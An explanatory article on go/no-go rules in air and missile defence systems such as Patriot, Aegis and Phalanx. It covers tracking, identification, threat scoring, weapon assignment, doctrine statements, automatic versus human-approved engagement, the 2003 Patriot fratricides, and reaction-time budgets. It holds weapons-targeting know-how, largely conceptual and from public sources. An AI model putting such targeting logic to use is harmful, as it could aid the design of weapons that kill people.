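# Go/no-go rules in military decision support: speed, unforeseen inputs and responsibility

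## What is a go/no-go rule, and where do armed forces use one?

Air and missile defence units face objects that may strike within minutes or seconds of appearing on radar, and they rely on computers to help decide which ones to shoot at. Suppose a battery is protecting an airfield with Rapier, a short-range missile system that was Britain's main air defence weapon in 2017, and its radar detects a fast object heading for the airfield. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that Rapier takes six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile. The battery must decide within that time whether to fire.

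Engineers and officers therefore have to make most of the decision in advance. They write down which measurements mark an object as a threat, and the battery's computer compares the radar data with what they wrote. SIPRI found that air defence systems generally identify incoming threats by two simple criteria, trajectory and velocity. A much simplified condition might give "go" if the object is closing on the airfield, is flying faster than a set speed, and has entered the zone in which the battery may fire, and "no-go" otherwise. This is a go/no-go rule, a condition written in advance whose output is one of two values, act or do not act. The trigger is the event or threshold that changes the output from no-go to go, which here might be the object crossing into the zone.

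The rule works on a track, not on the aircraft or missile itself. A track is the system's running record of one detected object, with its position, speed, course and identity. It can be wrong, and it can exist when there is no object. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts how electromagnetic interference appeared as a ballistic missile on an American Patriot unit's screens in Iraq in 2003. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

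Air defence systems often identify a track using identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since an airliner carries no military codes and the equipment on a friendly aircraft may have failed. Many systems also check the track against a map of zones in which they may engage. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of how people and machines share decisions in air defence, reports that this map draws on the known flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft.

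Every rule has a design envelope, the range of inputs and conditions for which its designers wrote and tested it. The envelope depends on the surroundings as much as on the weapon. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles just before they hit a ship. According to NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship-systems command, the navy has since adapted it to defend ground bases against rockets, artillery and mortars. The ship version can also engage fast attack boats, but the land version engages only projectiles in the air, which SIPRI attributes mainly to the greater danger of hitting the wrong thing on land. An unforeseen input is one that falls outside the design envelope, or one that falls inside it but means something the designers did not consider, as when a friendly aircraft flies like an attacking missile.

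### Fixed rules and learned models

Some newer military software also gives a yes-or-no answer, but nobody wrote the condition that determines it. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which Arthur Holland Michel prepared for the International Committee of the Red Cross, calls the older kind of software deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. His example is a tool that uses an aircraft's fuel and speed to calculate how far it can fly. A machine-learning system instead builds a model from examples. After it has been shown many objects that people have labelled as missiles, it classifies a new object by how closely it matches them.

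Holland Michel adds that learned models may give different outputs for the same input, because they include elements of randomness. This is true of only some models, since a trained model whose parameters no longer change can be as repeatable as any formula. A more reliable difference between fixed rules and learned models is where the condition comes from. Somebody wrote the fixed rule, so an engineer can point to the line that produced a go, but a learned model may have no such line.

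Fixed rules are legible, but they work badly for problems that their writers cannot reduce to explicit conditions. Adding more conditions helps only up to a point. According to an American army study cited in the ICRC report, rule-based decision aids of the 1980s became impossible to maintain once they held too many rules.

Aegis, the US Navy's main ship-defence system, and Patriot use fixed rules. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate learned models in weapons, quotes the journalist Sydney Freedberg, who described the two systems' software as "straightforward, deterministic IF-THEN codes". ARI has an interest in drawing a sharp contrast with learned models, but Freedberg's description agrees with Hawley's account of Patriot, which says its algorithms "operate in a black-and-white world".

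The labels that officials and manufacturers use do not reliably show which kind of software a weapon contains. In 2019 Vice Admiral Jon Hill, the director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said that artificial intelligence was already present in many American weapon systems 15 to 20 years earlier. The label "autonomous" has the same problem. Bode and Watts follow the roboticists' usage, in which an automated function performs a set sequence of actions, while an autonomous one selects among several actions based on sensor readings. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous in this sense, and so is an air defence computer that contains only fixed rules.

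### Warning, recommendation, command

The output of a go/no-go rule can be a warning to people, a recommendation to an operator or a command to a weapon, even when the condition and trigger are the same.

People who receive a warning learn that the condition has been met, but they must still work out what it means and what to do. Nuclear early warning is the gravest case. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) notes that a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. In that time, leaders must judge whether the attack is real and whether to respond. The chapter is about AI-enabled systems, but the flight time is the same whatever software is used.

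A recommendation proposes an action, such as engaging a particular track, which the operator accepts or rejects. A command goes straight to the launcher or the gun.

A decision support system is a computer system that gives a human decision-maker warnings, classifications or recommendations. The ICRC report distinguishes these systems from those that decide automatically, because decision support always leaves a decision for a person to make. It also notes that some tools that now support human decisions, such as automatic target recognition, could perform the same function in a weapon that acts without a person. Whether a rule counts as decision support therefore depends on how its output is used, not on the rule itself. A practical test is whether the weapon would fire if every person in the room did nothing. If it would, the output is a command rather than decision support.

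### Patriot's two modes

On many air defence systems, the crew can use a switch to set whether the system fires only on a human command (manual or semi-automatic mode) or fires unless a human stops it (automatic mode). Patriot, the US Army's long-range air and missile defence system, has both a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. According to Hawley, both modes begin with the same steps. The radar detects and classifies an object, people add what they know from other sources, and the question arises of whether it is hostile. The modes differ at the decision to engage, when Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode but fires in automatic mode unless an operator halts the engagement. In either mode, the crew can still abort a missile in flight.

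A person is in the loop if they must approve each action, and on the loop if they watch and can stop it. Usage varies in borderline cases. In one table, Bode and Watts count an operator as on the loop even where the machine needs approval before it attacks, because the machine has already chosen the target and the human only reacts to that choice. Under either usage, a Patriot battery can move from decision support to automatic engagement in the time it takes to change a setting, with the same radar, computer and crew.

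An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American anti-ballistic-missile system of the early 1970s built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. The rule was therefore designed for Safeguard's conditions, not from an analysis of what Patriot needed. Patriot works lower down, in crowded air where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was to leave the automatic mode off. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley writes that engaging a ballistic missile is too complex, and leaves too little time, for people to take part directly.

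In 2003, an order to prepare launchers led a Patriot battery to destroy a US Navy F-18 because the system was in automatic mode. After a Patriot unit had shot down a British Tornado, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode, apparently because they wanted a second look before anything fired. When interference then appeared that looked like a ballistic missile, the tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The tactical director either did not know the mode or, Hawley suggests, forgot it under pressure.

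### Where such rules are in use

The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes Aegis, used on American cruisers and destroyers, as joining radar, computers and missiles into one system "from detection to kill". Crews set its automatic responses by loading and activating if-then rules known as doctrine statements. Patriot applies its rules on land, against both aircraft and ballistic missiles. The Phalanx gun automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages a target, then assesses whether it has destroyed it, according to the U.S. Navy's fact file. Israel's Iron Dome protects a wider area than a gun like Phalanx can, such as a city or a stretch of border. Missile warning centres apply rules to data from satellites and radars and send the output to people.

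The practice is old. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, notes in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that the early weapons in which sensor input could trigger force were mainly air defence systems, such as Phalanx and its Dutch counterpart Goalkeeper. SIPRI gives an earlier example, the Mark 56, which Bell Laboratories and the Radiation Laboratory at MIT developed during the Second World War. Radars and fire-control computers have improved a great deal since, but SIPRI judges that the operating principle has not changed.

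Automatic air defence systems are also widespread. SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with them in 2017, 63 of which had deployed more than one type. Bode and Watts still relied on that figure in 2021, and no later worldwide count seems to have replaced it, so it is best read as a historical minimum. It counts countries that own the systems, and governments publish little about how many ever switch them to automatic. Sales figures need similar care. The manufacturer's brochure, General Dynamics' *PHALANX Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024), gives a total of over 850 Phalanx systems for 24 nations, but Bode and Watts had already reported over 850 as the total by 2017.

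The most detailed public description of what these systems do automatically is a catalogue that Ingvild Bode, of the University of Southern Denmark, and Tom Watts, of Hertfordshire University, published with their 2021 study. It covers 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have used. Eleven are close-in weapons like Phalanx, the last line of defence around a ship or base. Another eleven, including Patriot and Iron Dome, defend an area, and six are built mainly to intercept ballistic missiles. Each entry lists the system's maker, users, history, range, targets and upgrades, and describes which steps of an engagement it can perform by itself. Where figures exist, the entry also gives the system's response time and how many targets it can track and engage at once.

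Bode and Watts chose the systems to cover all three types, the main producing countries and the period from the 1970s onwards. They deliberately included two that campaigners against autonomous weapons had regarded as unproblematic, Phalanx and Iron Dome, and three involved in the destruction of airliners: Aegis, the Russian Buk and the Russian Tor-M1. This selection suits their argument that human control over such weapons has weakened, but it rules out using the catalogue to estimate how often air defence systems go wrong.

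Bode and Watts used public sources: manufacturers' marketing, defence ministry releases, think-tank reports, press coverage and existing databases. They warn that many capabilities are secret, and that manufacturers may overstate what a product can do and are unlikely to announce a failed test. "Autonomous" in a brochure sometimes means only that a battery can work without the rest of the air defence network. Some systems, such as Russia's A-135 missile defence, were left out because they could find almost nothing about how these were automated. The rules of engagement, which set out when a crew may use force, are also mostly not public, so a system that can fire automatically may never operate that way. Bode and Watts ask readers to treat the entries as indicative rather than definite.

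## How does a rule turn sensor data into a go or a no-go?

An air defence computer turns radar echoes into a go or a no-go in several steps, most of which discard information. It registers a faint echo as a detection, combines scattered detections into a track, and labels an object whose identity is doubtful. The go/no-go rule comes late in this chain, so it can use only the information that the earlier steps have kept.

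Young (1992) recounts in *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* that just after the Second World War, a warship's sensors and weapons were independent of one another, and sailors coordinated them by hand. Radar-directed anti-aircraft weapons ended this, because only a computer could do the calculations needed to control a radar and a missile together.

*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification for combat system manuals, divides a combat system's work into four functions: detecting an object and entering it in the system, tracking and identifying it, judging the threat and choosing a weapon for it, and engaging it and assessing the result. In *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, William Bath (2020) of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which advises the navy on these systems, sorts the same work into detecting, controlling and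 engaging, with control covering the steps from identifying a target to deciding to engage it.

### Detection and tracking

A radar sends out pulses and measures the energy that comes back. Some of it comes from aircraft and missiles, and some from waves, rain, birds or electrical noise in the receiver. The signal processor compares each return with a threshold and reports a detection if the return is stronger. This comparison is the first step in the chain that turns a continuous quantity into a yes or a no.

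Setting the threshold is a compromise between avoiding false detections and detecting real objects early. If a radar examines a million small cells of sky on each scan, and noise alone crosses the threshold in one cell in a million, the radar will report about one nonexistent object per scan. Engineers can raise the threshold to get rid of these false detections, but the radar will then detect a small or distant missile later, once the missile is closer and its echo is stronger.

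The next step turns detections into tracks. The computer works out which detections belong to the same object (association), then smooths them into an estimate of the object's position and velocity (filtering). Bath lists several things that can upset this process, including large measurement errors, infrequent measurements, and objects that fly close together or move unpredictably. Association is also a yes-or-no choice, because a detection either joins an existing track or does not. A wrong choice can merge two aircraft into one track or split one aircraft into two tracks. A rule that uses only the finished track's position, speed and identity takes no account of how close that choice was.

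Heavier smoothing makes a speed estimate steadier but slower to respond when an aircraft turns. According to Bath, most combat systems therefore filter the same measurements differently for different functions. Whichever filter is used, the speed in a go/no-go rule is an estimate with an error. For example, a rule might have a limit of 300 metres per second when an aircraft is flying at 295. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 metres per second, about one estimate in six will be above the limit.

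A track good enough to watch an aircraft is usually not good enough to guide a weapon to it. Most weapons need what Bath calls a fire-control-quality track. To produce one, the radar must measure the object more often or with different pulses, or another sensor must help. The radar's time is limited, so the computer has to prioritise some objects before anyone has decided to shoot at them.

Ships and aircraft also exchange tracks over data links, and the computer must combine the tracks into a single picture. Bath points out that units of different ages and missions follow different rules for assigning identities, and that the links add delays, biases and gaps. Two ships may therefore start with different labels for the same aircraft.

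### Identification and classification

Identification combines a track with IFF replies, intelligence and whatever else the crew knows to produce a label such as friendly, hostile or unknown. Rules also govern this step on American warships. Bath explains that identification doctrine specifies which further pieces of sensor evidence are needed, in the circumstances, to identify a target conclusively. The label changes all at once when the last required piece arrives, even though the evidence accumulates gradually.

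An aircraft labelled "unknown" may still be a possible target. The survey *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007) describes a ground-based air defence system in which tracks labelled hostile and unknown both go forward to threat evaluation. From then on, the system may treat all of them as threats. Unless a later rule uses the label again, this can erase the difference between good evidence of hostility and a lack of evidence either way.

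Classification establishes what kind of object a track represents, not whose side it is on. Patriot's computer classifies a track largely by comparing flight features such as speed, altitude and path with stored profiles for several kinds of target, including aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. The profiles reflect differences in how these objects can move. A ballistic missile whose motor has burned out coasts along an arc set by gravity and air resistance, while a piloted aircraft can level off or turn. An anti-radiation missile typically approaches the radar fast and on a descending path.

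The exact limits of the profiles are secret, but the method's weakness is clear without them. The computer cannot directly measure what an object is, so anything that flies within a missile's profile can be labeled a missile, as a British Tornado was in 2003. If a Patriot crew has switched on the automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the label determines whether the launcher waits for a person's approval.

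### Threat evaluation

Threat evaluation ranks the labelled tracks by the danger they pose. Roux and van Vuuren report that systems typically assess capability and intent. Capability is an aircraft's ability to do damage, which depends on its weapons, the size of its formation and its distance from what the battery is defending. Intent is the will to do damage, which the computer has to infer from signs such as speed, heading and altitude, emissions from a fire-control radar, or manoeuvres that seem meant to avoid tracking. They consider capability fairly straightforward to assess and intent much harder, because judging intent is often subjective. An aircraft descending towards an airfield, for example, may be attacking it or landing there.

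Governments and manufacturers keep the working formulas secret, but a simple score shows the principle. Let **r** be an aircraft's position relative to the defended asset and **v** its velocity relative to it. If the aircraft holds its course and speed, it will be closest to the asset after a time

t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

and its distance from the asset at that moment will be

d = |**r** + **v**t|.

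A threat score T can then combine urgency with aim:

T = w₁(1 − t/120) + w₂(1 − d/20).

Here t is in seconds, d is in kilometres, and a negative bracket counts as zero. The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to one. The limits of 120 seconds and 20 kilometres and the values that follow are invented.

Suppose two aircraft will both reach their closest point in 30 seconds, one 2 kilometres from the asset and the other 16 kilometres. With w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.6, the nearer aircraft scores 0.84 and the farther one 0.42. If the system treats any score above 0.6 as a threat, only the nearer aircraft counts as one. If an officer then decides that urgency matters more and sets w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.2, the scores become 0.78 and 0.64, and both aircraft count as threats although neither has changed course. The classification therefore depends on people's judgements about the weights and the threshold.

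Iron Dome can use a more direct test because the rockets it mostly faces do not steer. Once a rocket's motor has burned out, the computer can extend its path to the ground and compare the predicted impact point with a map of the areas the battery protects. The system proposes or begins an interception if the point lies in a protected area, and holds fire to save an interceptor if it lies in open country or the sea. The no-go depends on where the rocket will land, not on who fired it, so the system may hold fire even when a rocket is plainly hostile.

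The predicted point is itself uncertain. Without air resistance, a rocket that leaves flat ground at speed v and angle θ lands at a distance

R = v² sin 2θ / g,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Because the speed is squared, an error of 1 per cent in the speed produces an error of about 2 per cent in the distance, or 200 metres for a rocket with a range of 10 kilometres. Air resistance and wind add further error. A battery that held fire whenever the predicted point lay just outside a town would let some rockets fall inside it, so the protected area on the map needs a margin. The prediction improves as the radar collects more measurements, but each extra second of tracking leaves less time to intercept.

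### Weapon assignment

Weapon assignment takes in the ranked threats and the available weapons, and produces a plan of which weapon should engage which threat. Truter (2016), in *Development and Demonstration of a Performance Evaluation Framework*, gives the usual aim as minimising the combined survival probability of the threats, with each one weighted by its threat value. In symbols, the problem is to minimise

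Σᵢ Vᵢ Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ.

Vᵢ is the threat value of track i, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon j destroys it. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon j engages track i and 0 if not. Each weapon can engage at most one track, so its xᵢⱼ values add up to no more than 1. If the shots succeed or fail independently, the product is the probability that track i survives everything fired at it.

Roux and van Vuuren distinguish two ways of assigning weapons to threats. A threat-by-threat method assigns the best weapon to the most dangerous threat, the best remaining weapon to the next, and so on. A multi-threat method looks for the best overall plan. The first is quick, but it can waste a good weapon. Suppose two threats have values of 1.0 and 0.9. A missile launcher has a 0.9 chance of destroying the more dangerous threat and a 0.8 chance of destroying the other, while a gun has chances of 0.8 and 0.1.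 The threat-by-threat method assigns the missile launcher to the more dangerous threat and the gun to the other, for a total weighted survival of 0.1 + 0.81 = 0.91. Swapping the weapons reduces the total to 0.2 + 0.18 = 0.38.

With two weapons, a computer can try every plan. With ten weapons and ten threats, each weapon can target any one of the threats or hold fire, so there are 11¹⁰ plans, or about 26 billion. Roux and van Vuuren cite a proof by Lloyd and Witsenhausen that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. A system under attack may therefore have to use a good plan that it can find quickly instead of searching for the best one. The plan still follows from fixed instructions, but an officer can no longer check it by glancing at the inputs, as they could with a simple rule.

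One shot per threat is seldom enough. Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001), in *Integrated Ship Defense*, set out the arithmetic for a ship under attack by several missiles at once. If each engagement defeats a missile with probability Pₑ and the ship can engage each missile M times, the probability of defeating any one of them is

P_def = 1 − (1 − Pₑ)^M.

The probability of defeating all N missiles in the raid is then (P_def)^N. With Pₑ = 0.8 and four incoming missiles, the ship has an 85 per cent chance of stopping them all if it can engage each missile twice, and a 97 per cent chance if it can engage each three times. Prengaman and colleagues conclude that a ship typically needs three engagements against each threat, preferably with different types of weapon. A go decision that leaves time for only one engagement may therefore be of little use.

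In a ground-based system, the plan usually goes to an operator as a proposal, as Truter describes. Roux and van Vuuren note that ships often run the whole process automatically when defending themselves, because a lone ship has only one asset to protect and its main threats are weapons fired from a distance.

### Doctrine statements and the engagement mode

Once a track has been labelled, ranked and matched with a weapon, the computer compares it with the rules that the crew has made active, which the US Navy calls doctrine. According to Bath, these rules record what the crew knows before a battle, such as who the likely enemy is, what weapons it has and roughly how an attack would develop.

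An Aegis doctrine statement links a condition to an action. An invented example might read, "If a track is a hostile missile within 30 kilometres in the northern sector, engage it with a medium-range missile." The statement takes the track's fields as input and outputs the action, or nothing if the track does not meet the condition.

A rule can trigger actions other than a shot. Schmid, Zitzman and colleagues at APL write in *Next Generation Combat Systems* (2005) that Aegis and similar systems already automate, or help people with, decisions about identification, engagement and radar control. They wanted to extend Aegis's "automated doctrine" to more actions, including issuing an alert, making a recommendation, highlighting something on a display and changing another component's settings. They expect that after the first confirmed ballistic missile launch, a force might switch many of its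 controls to respond more aggressively and with less confirmation from commanders. A single event could then change the conditions under which later tracks produce a go.

The engagement mode determines whether a go waits for a person's order or leads to a launch unless someone stops it. The navy's specification for manuals distinguishes manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation of a ship's combat system. It also requires the manuals to cover doctrine management, which the crew uses to enter doctrine by hand. Because a doctrine statement applies only to tracks that meet its condition, a crew can in principle limit the automatic response to a narrow class of threats, such as fast missiles from one direction, and decide about everything else itself.

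Crews largely decide how autonomously Aegis operates. In The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis*, Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, said that the system "theoretically could operate fully autonomously" and that the choice depends on how much its operators trust it. He described operators who follow what the system is doing and intervene only to veto it, which the navy calls command by negation. Lockheed Martin develops Aegis and has an interest in operators trusting it, but his account fits the design of doctrine, which leaves the settings to the crew.

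Crews can struggle to know what they have set. Schmid and colleagues note that working out "what will the system do if I leave it alone" is not trivial. Each statement may be easy to read, but the response to a particular aircraft depends on every active statement, the mode, and the labels that earlier steps have attached to the track.

Prengaman and colleagues describe the Ship Self-Defense System, which protects American aircraft carriers and amphibious ships. It has to work automatically because some missiles leave too little time for a manual decision. The system takes a false action when it responds to a track with no real object behind it, or to a real object that is no threat. Launching a missile at such a track does far more harm than pointing a radar illuminator at it. The developers therefore recognised that each phase of an engagement needed its own limit on the probability of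 a false action, based on the damage a mistake in that phase would cause. Preparatory steps can then begin on weaker evidence than a launch.

After a go, the weapon control software calculates when the weapon can launch and where it could meet the target. If no feasible launch time remains, the system holds fire despite the go. If the weapon does launch, the last step is to judge from sensor data whether the target has been destroyed. If it has not, the track goes back for another engagement, provided enough time and missiles remain.

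### Writing rules of engagement as software

People normally interpret a force's rules of engagement. In his 2009 master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System*, US Navy officer Joshua Sanders proposes that a computer apply them instead. He argues that missile defence leaves no time for people to take part except by overriding the system, so the computer must do all the checking and enforcement.

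His design adds a rules-of-engagement unit to the software that manages a battle. One part is an expert system, which holds the rules and draws conclusions from them. The other stores knowledge about sensors, weapons and the chain of command, such as which submarine carries which missile. The unit receives data about a threat and returns "Shoot", "Don't Shoot" or "Wait".

Sanders drafts ten policies for it. One permits a shot if three sources supply intercept data, or if two do and an authorised operator has approved the lower number. Another requires a calculated chance of success of at least 80 per cent. Others require that the stored knowledge be no more than ten days old, that the engagement take place a set distance from foreign airspace (he suggests 300 miles), and that the weapon behave as its type normally does. The last policy permits a shot unless higher leadership overrides the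 system, so it does not require leadership's explicit approval.

If all ten of these policies have to hold, a calculated chance of 79 per cent means no shot, even against a warhead that is falling on a city and that nothing else can stop. A database that was recent enough yesterday can also be too old today and block an interception.

However, it is unclear whether all ten policies have to hold. Sanders calls them constraints, which suggests that a shot must satisfy every one, but he words each as "Shoot if", which suggests that any one is enough. The difference matters in the three sample rules he writes for the computer. The first gives "Shoot" when three sources supply data. The second gives "Don't Shoot" when only two do and nobody has submitted an override. The third gives "Shoot" when the track has coordinates, a time, a speed and a weapon type. If only two sources have produced a complete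 track and nobody has submitted an override, the second rule gives "Don't Shoot" and the third gives "Shoot", and no rule gives "Wait".

Sanders lists detecting conflicts between rules as one of the unit's functions, but he leaves resolving them to future work and asks whether the system or a maintainer should do it. He based the design on four simple scenarios and did not build or test the unit. His thesis is useful here because it makes public the kind of rules that operational systems keep secret, and readers can see the gaps in them.

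### A worked example

The same problems appear in a much smaller rule. The rule, its limits and the four tracks in the table are invented. A ship's computer gives a go if a track has given no friendly IFF reply, is closing on the ship, is travelling faster than 300 metres per second, and is less than 20 kilometres away. Otherwise, it gives a no-go.

| Track | Friendly IFF reply? | Closing? | Speed | Range | Output |
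|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | 600 m/s | 15 km | Go |
| B | Yes | Yes | 320 m/s | 12 km | No-go |
| C | No | Yes | 240 m/s | 18 km | No-go |
| D | Blank | Yes | 420 m/s | 9 km | Depends on the default |

Track A is an incoming missile, B is a returning friendly fighter, and C is an airliner. D is an aircraft that the ship's IFF equipment has not yet been able to query. The computer has only the fields in the table, not these descriptions.

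The rule is deterministic, so the fields of track A always produce a go, whether a computer or an officer with a pencil applies the rule. Four yes-or-no conditions allow sixteen combinations, and only one produces a go. This makes the rule easy to check, but a small change in the input can still change the output. The airliner fails only the speed condition. Radar measures speed over the ground, so a tailwind of 65 metres per second would raise the airliner's reading from 240 to 305 and change the output to a go, even if the pilot had done nothing different.

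Suppose the crew adds a second rule to protect airliners, which gives a no-go for any track inside a civil air corridor. If the missile, track A, flies through the corridor, the original rule gives a go and the new one gives a no-go. Both rules are working as intended, and neither settles the conflict, so somebody has to decide in advance which takes precedence. If the no-go takes precedence, an enemy can protect a missile by flying it through the corridor. Giving precedence to the go would mean the corridor protects only tracks that already had a no-go under the original rule. If the computer applies the first matching rule in its list, precedence depends on the order in which someone typed the rules.

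When information is incomplete, as it is for Track D, the rule needs a default output. If each of the four conditions can be yes, no or blank, there are 81 combinations. In 65 of them, at least one condition has failed, so the output is a no-go regardless of any blanks. One combination meets every condition. The default matters only in the other 15, where at least one condition is unknown and every known condition points to a threat.

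Programmers can choose a default without noticing. If the software checks for a friendly reply and finds none, it may treat the blank in track D as "no reply" and give a go. If the speed were blank instead and the software stored it as zero, the track would fail the speed condition and get a no-go. Filling the gap with "nothing" would put a friendly aircraft at risk in the first case and the ship in the second.

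A third output, such as Sanders's "Wait", would refer track D to a person or allow time for another IFF query. But at 420 metres per second, the aircraft covers 9 kilometres in about 21 seconds. If no answer comes in that time, waiting has the same effect as a no-go.

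## How much time does an automatic decision save?

An automatic decision saves the time a person would have spent making it. When a fast missile is approaching a ship, a few seconds can determine whether the crew is able to fire at it. The saving makes no difference if the crew has time to spare, or if another part of the response is slower.

### A time budget for one missile

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, so the curve of the earth hides it from a ship's radar for most of its flight. The distance at which it comes into view, the radar horizon, is roughly

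d = 4.12(√a + √m),

where d is in kilometres, and a and m are the heights of the antenna and the missile in metres. The factor 4.12 allows for the way air normally bends radar waves. An antenna at 20 metres can detect a missile at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away.

Suppose the crew must intercept the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship. If the missile flies at v kilometres per second, the time available for the decision is

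t = (d − 5)/v − f − s,

where f is the interceptor's flight time and s is the time the ship needs to detect and track the missile. The table compares a supersonic missile with a subsonic one, using 5 seconds for f and 8 seconds for s.

| | Missile at 900 m/s | Missile at 300 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to 5 km | 25 s | 75 s |
| Interceptor's flight | −5 s | −5 s |
| Detection and tracking | −8 s | −8 s |
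| Left for the decision | 12 s | 62 s |
| Left after a 10-second approval | 2 s | 52 s |
| Left after a 15-second approval | −3 s | 47 s |

All the heights, speeds, distances and times are assumptions. With these values, an officer can approve a shot at the subsonic missile and still have most of a minute left. Against the supersonic missile, a 10-second approval leaves just enough time, but a 15-second approval takes 3 seconds too long, so the interceptor would meet the missile less than 4 kilometres from the ship.

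If the computer fires without delay, the interceptor meets the supersonic missile nearly 11 kilometres from the ship. If it misses, the ship has a little over a second to recognise the miss and launch another interceptor in time to stop the missile. A crew that needs 10 seconds for approval could also get two shots by launching both interceptors together, but it would use up the second interceptor even if the first hit.

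The result is sensitive to the assumptions. An interceptor that flies 5 kilometres in 5 seconds must average 1,000 metres per second. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives an average of 350 metres per second for Sea Sparrow, which became NATO's standard missile for ship self-defence. At that speed the interceptor needs 14 seconds to cover the distance, which leaves only 3 seconds to decide about the supersonic missile.

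The horizon also varies with the weather. CIMSEC, a naval affairs website, notes that refraction can let a ship detect sea-skimming missiles many tens of miles beyond the usual horizon, but can also create false contacts. Prengaman and colleagues report that during sea trials of the Ship Self-Defense System, a layer of air trapped radar waves near the surface, and echoes from several hundred miles away appeared as dense false alarms. They use an effective horizon of only 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometres) in their own calculation. With that horizon, the budget above leaves 2 seconds to decide about the supersonic missile.

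Some missiles also change speed in flight. The Russian SS-N-27B, known as Sizzler, approaches at subsonic speed until it is within 10 nautical miles of its target, then releases a warhead that flies at three times the speed of sound. A crew that saw it cross the horizon at 300 metres per second might expect to have 62 seconds to decide, but would have about 31.

### How long does a person take?

The approval time is the least supported number in the time budget. Prengaman and colleagues say a manual decision takes "typically 15 s" and conclude that it cannot fit into the 20 seconds a supersonic missile takes to fly from their horizon to the ship. They give no data for the 15 seconds. The figure may reflect long experience at the Applied Physics Laboratory, but readers cannot tell whether it describes a crew that is well drilled, average, or just awake.

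Official descriptions are vaguer. Watermolen (2025), in *The shield of the fleet*, an article from the navy centre that helps develop and test Aegis, writes that Aegis compresses the process from detection to engagement "into seconds". She quotes the centre's Aegis programme director saying much the same, but gives no measured times. In her account operators still select the weapon, so the time presumably includes some human work. A navy training text, *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, puts the time between detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it at less than a minute, but this is the time available to a crew rather than a measured response time.

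The best public evidence on automatic engagement comes from live trials. Prengaman and colleagues report that the Ship Self-Defense System worked in fully automatic mode against supersonic targets that imitated enemy missiles, on a test ship with nobody aboard. An earlier evaluation had used only subsonic targets because the ship had a crew. The trials show that the system can complete an engagement without people, but not how much time this saved, because the article gives no reaction times or comparison with a crew.

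### Simulations at the Naval Postgraduate School

Two student projects at the US Naval Postgraduate School have tried to work out how much human delay a defence can tolerate. In *Integrated Electronic Warfare Systems aboard the United States Navy 21st Century Warship*, Andrews, Artelt and colleagues (2009) simulated a ship that uses electronic emissions to defeat incoming missiles. They calculated that a missile at Mach 3 would cover the last 16 kilometres in 16 seconds, so the ship had to respond within 14 seconds, and preferably within 12.

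They then added an officer to the simulation and assigned estimated delays to different levels of automation on a ten-level scale by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. The delay was 30 seconds for an officer with no help from the computer, 15 for one choosing from a full list of options, 8 for one considering a single suggestion, and 4 for one with a brief chance to veto an automatic action. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of delay and attack size, with two missiles arriving together in a light attack and seven in a heavy one.

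| Human delay | Average response, light attack | Average response, heavy attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 s | 10.3 s |
| 4 s | 9.7 s | 11.1 s |
| 6 s | 11.0 s | 15.1 s |
| 8 s | 12.4 s | 13.4 s |
| 10 s | 13.7 s | 17.0 s |
| 15 s | 17.0 s | 17.6 s |
| 30 s | 27.0 s | 28.3 s |

Andrews and colleagues recommend a delay of at most 8 seconds in light and moderate attacks, and only a 4-second veto in heavy ones. The case for allowing less delay in heavy attacks is convincing, but the case for these exact limits is not. A 10-second delay in a light attack and an 8-second delay in a heavy one would also meet the 14-second limit. In heavy attacks, a 6-second delay even produced a slower response than an 8-second one. Andrews and colleagues treat the 6-second run as an outlier and attribute it to unusually long charging and transition times in the simulated equipment. The averages also hide some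 very slow responses. Even with no human delay, the slowest response in the light attack took 88 seconds.

Their more complete model adds guns and missiles, which hit about 70 per cent of their targets whether the human delay was zero or averaged 35 seconds. This is because the model determines each hit by a random draw with a fixed probability and never checks whether the attacking missile has already reached the ship. Andrews and colleagues interpret a rise in average misses from 15.10 to 15.17 as an effect of the delay, but average hits also rose slightly. The model therefore cannot show whether a slower decision reduces the number of hits.

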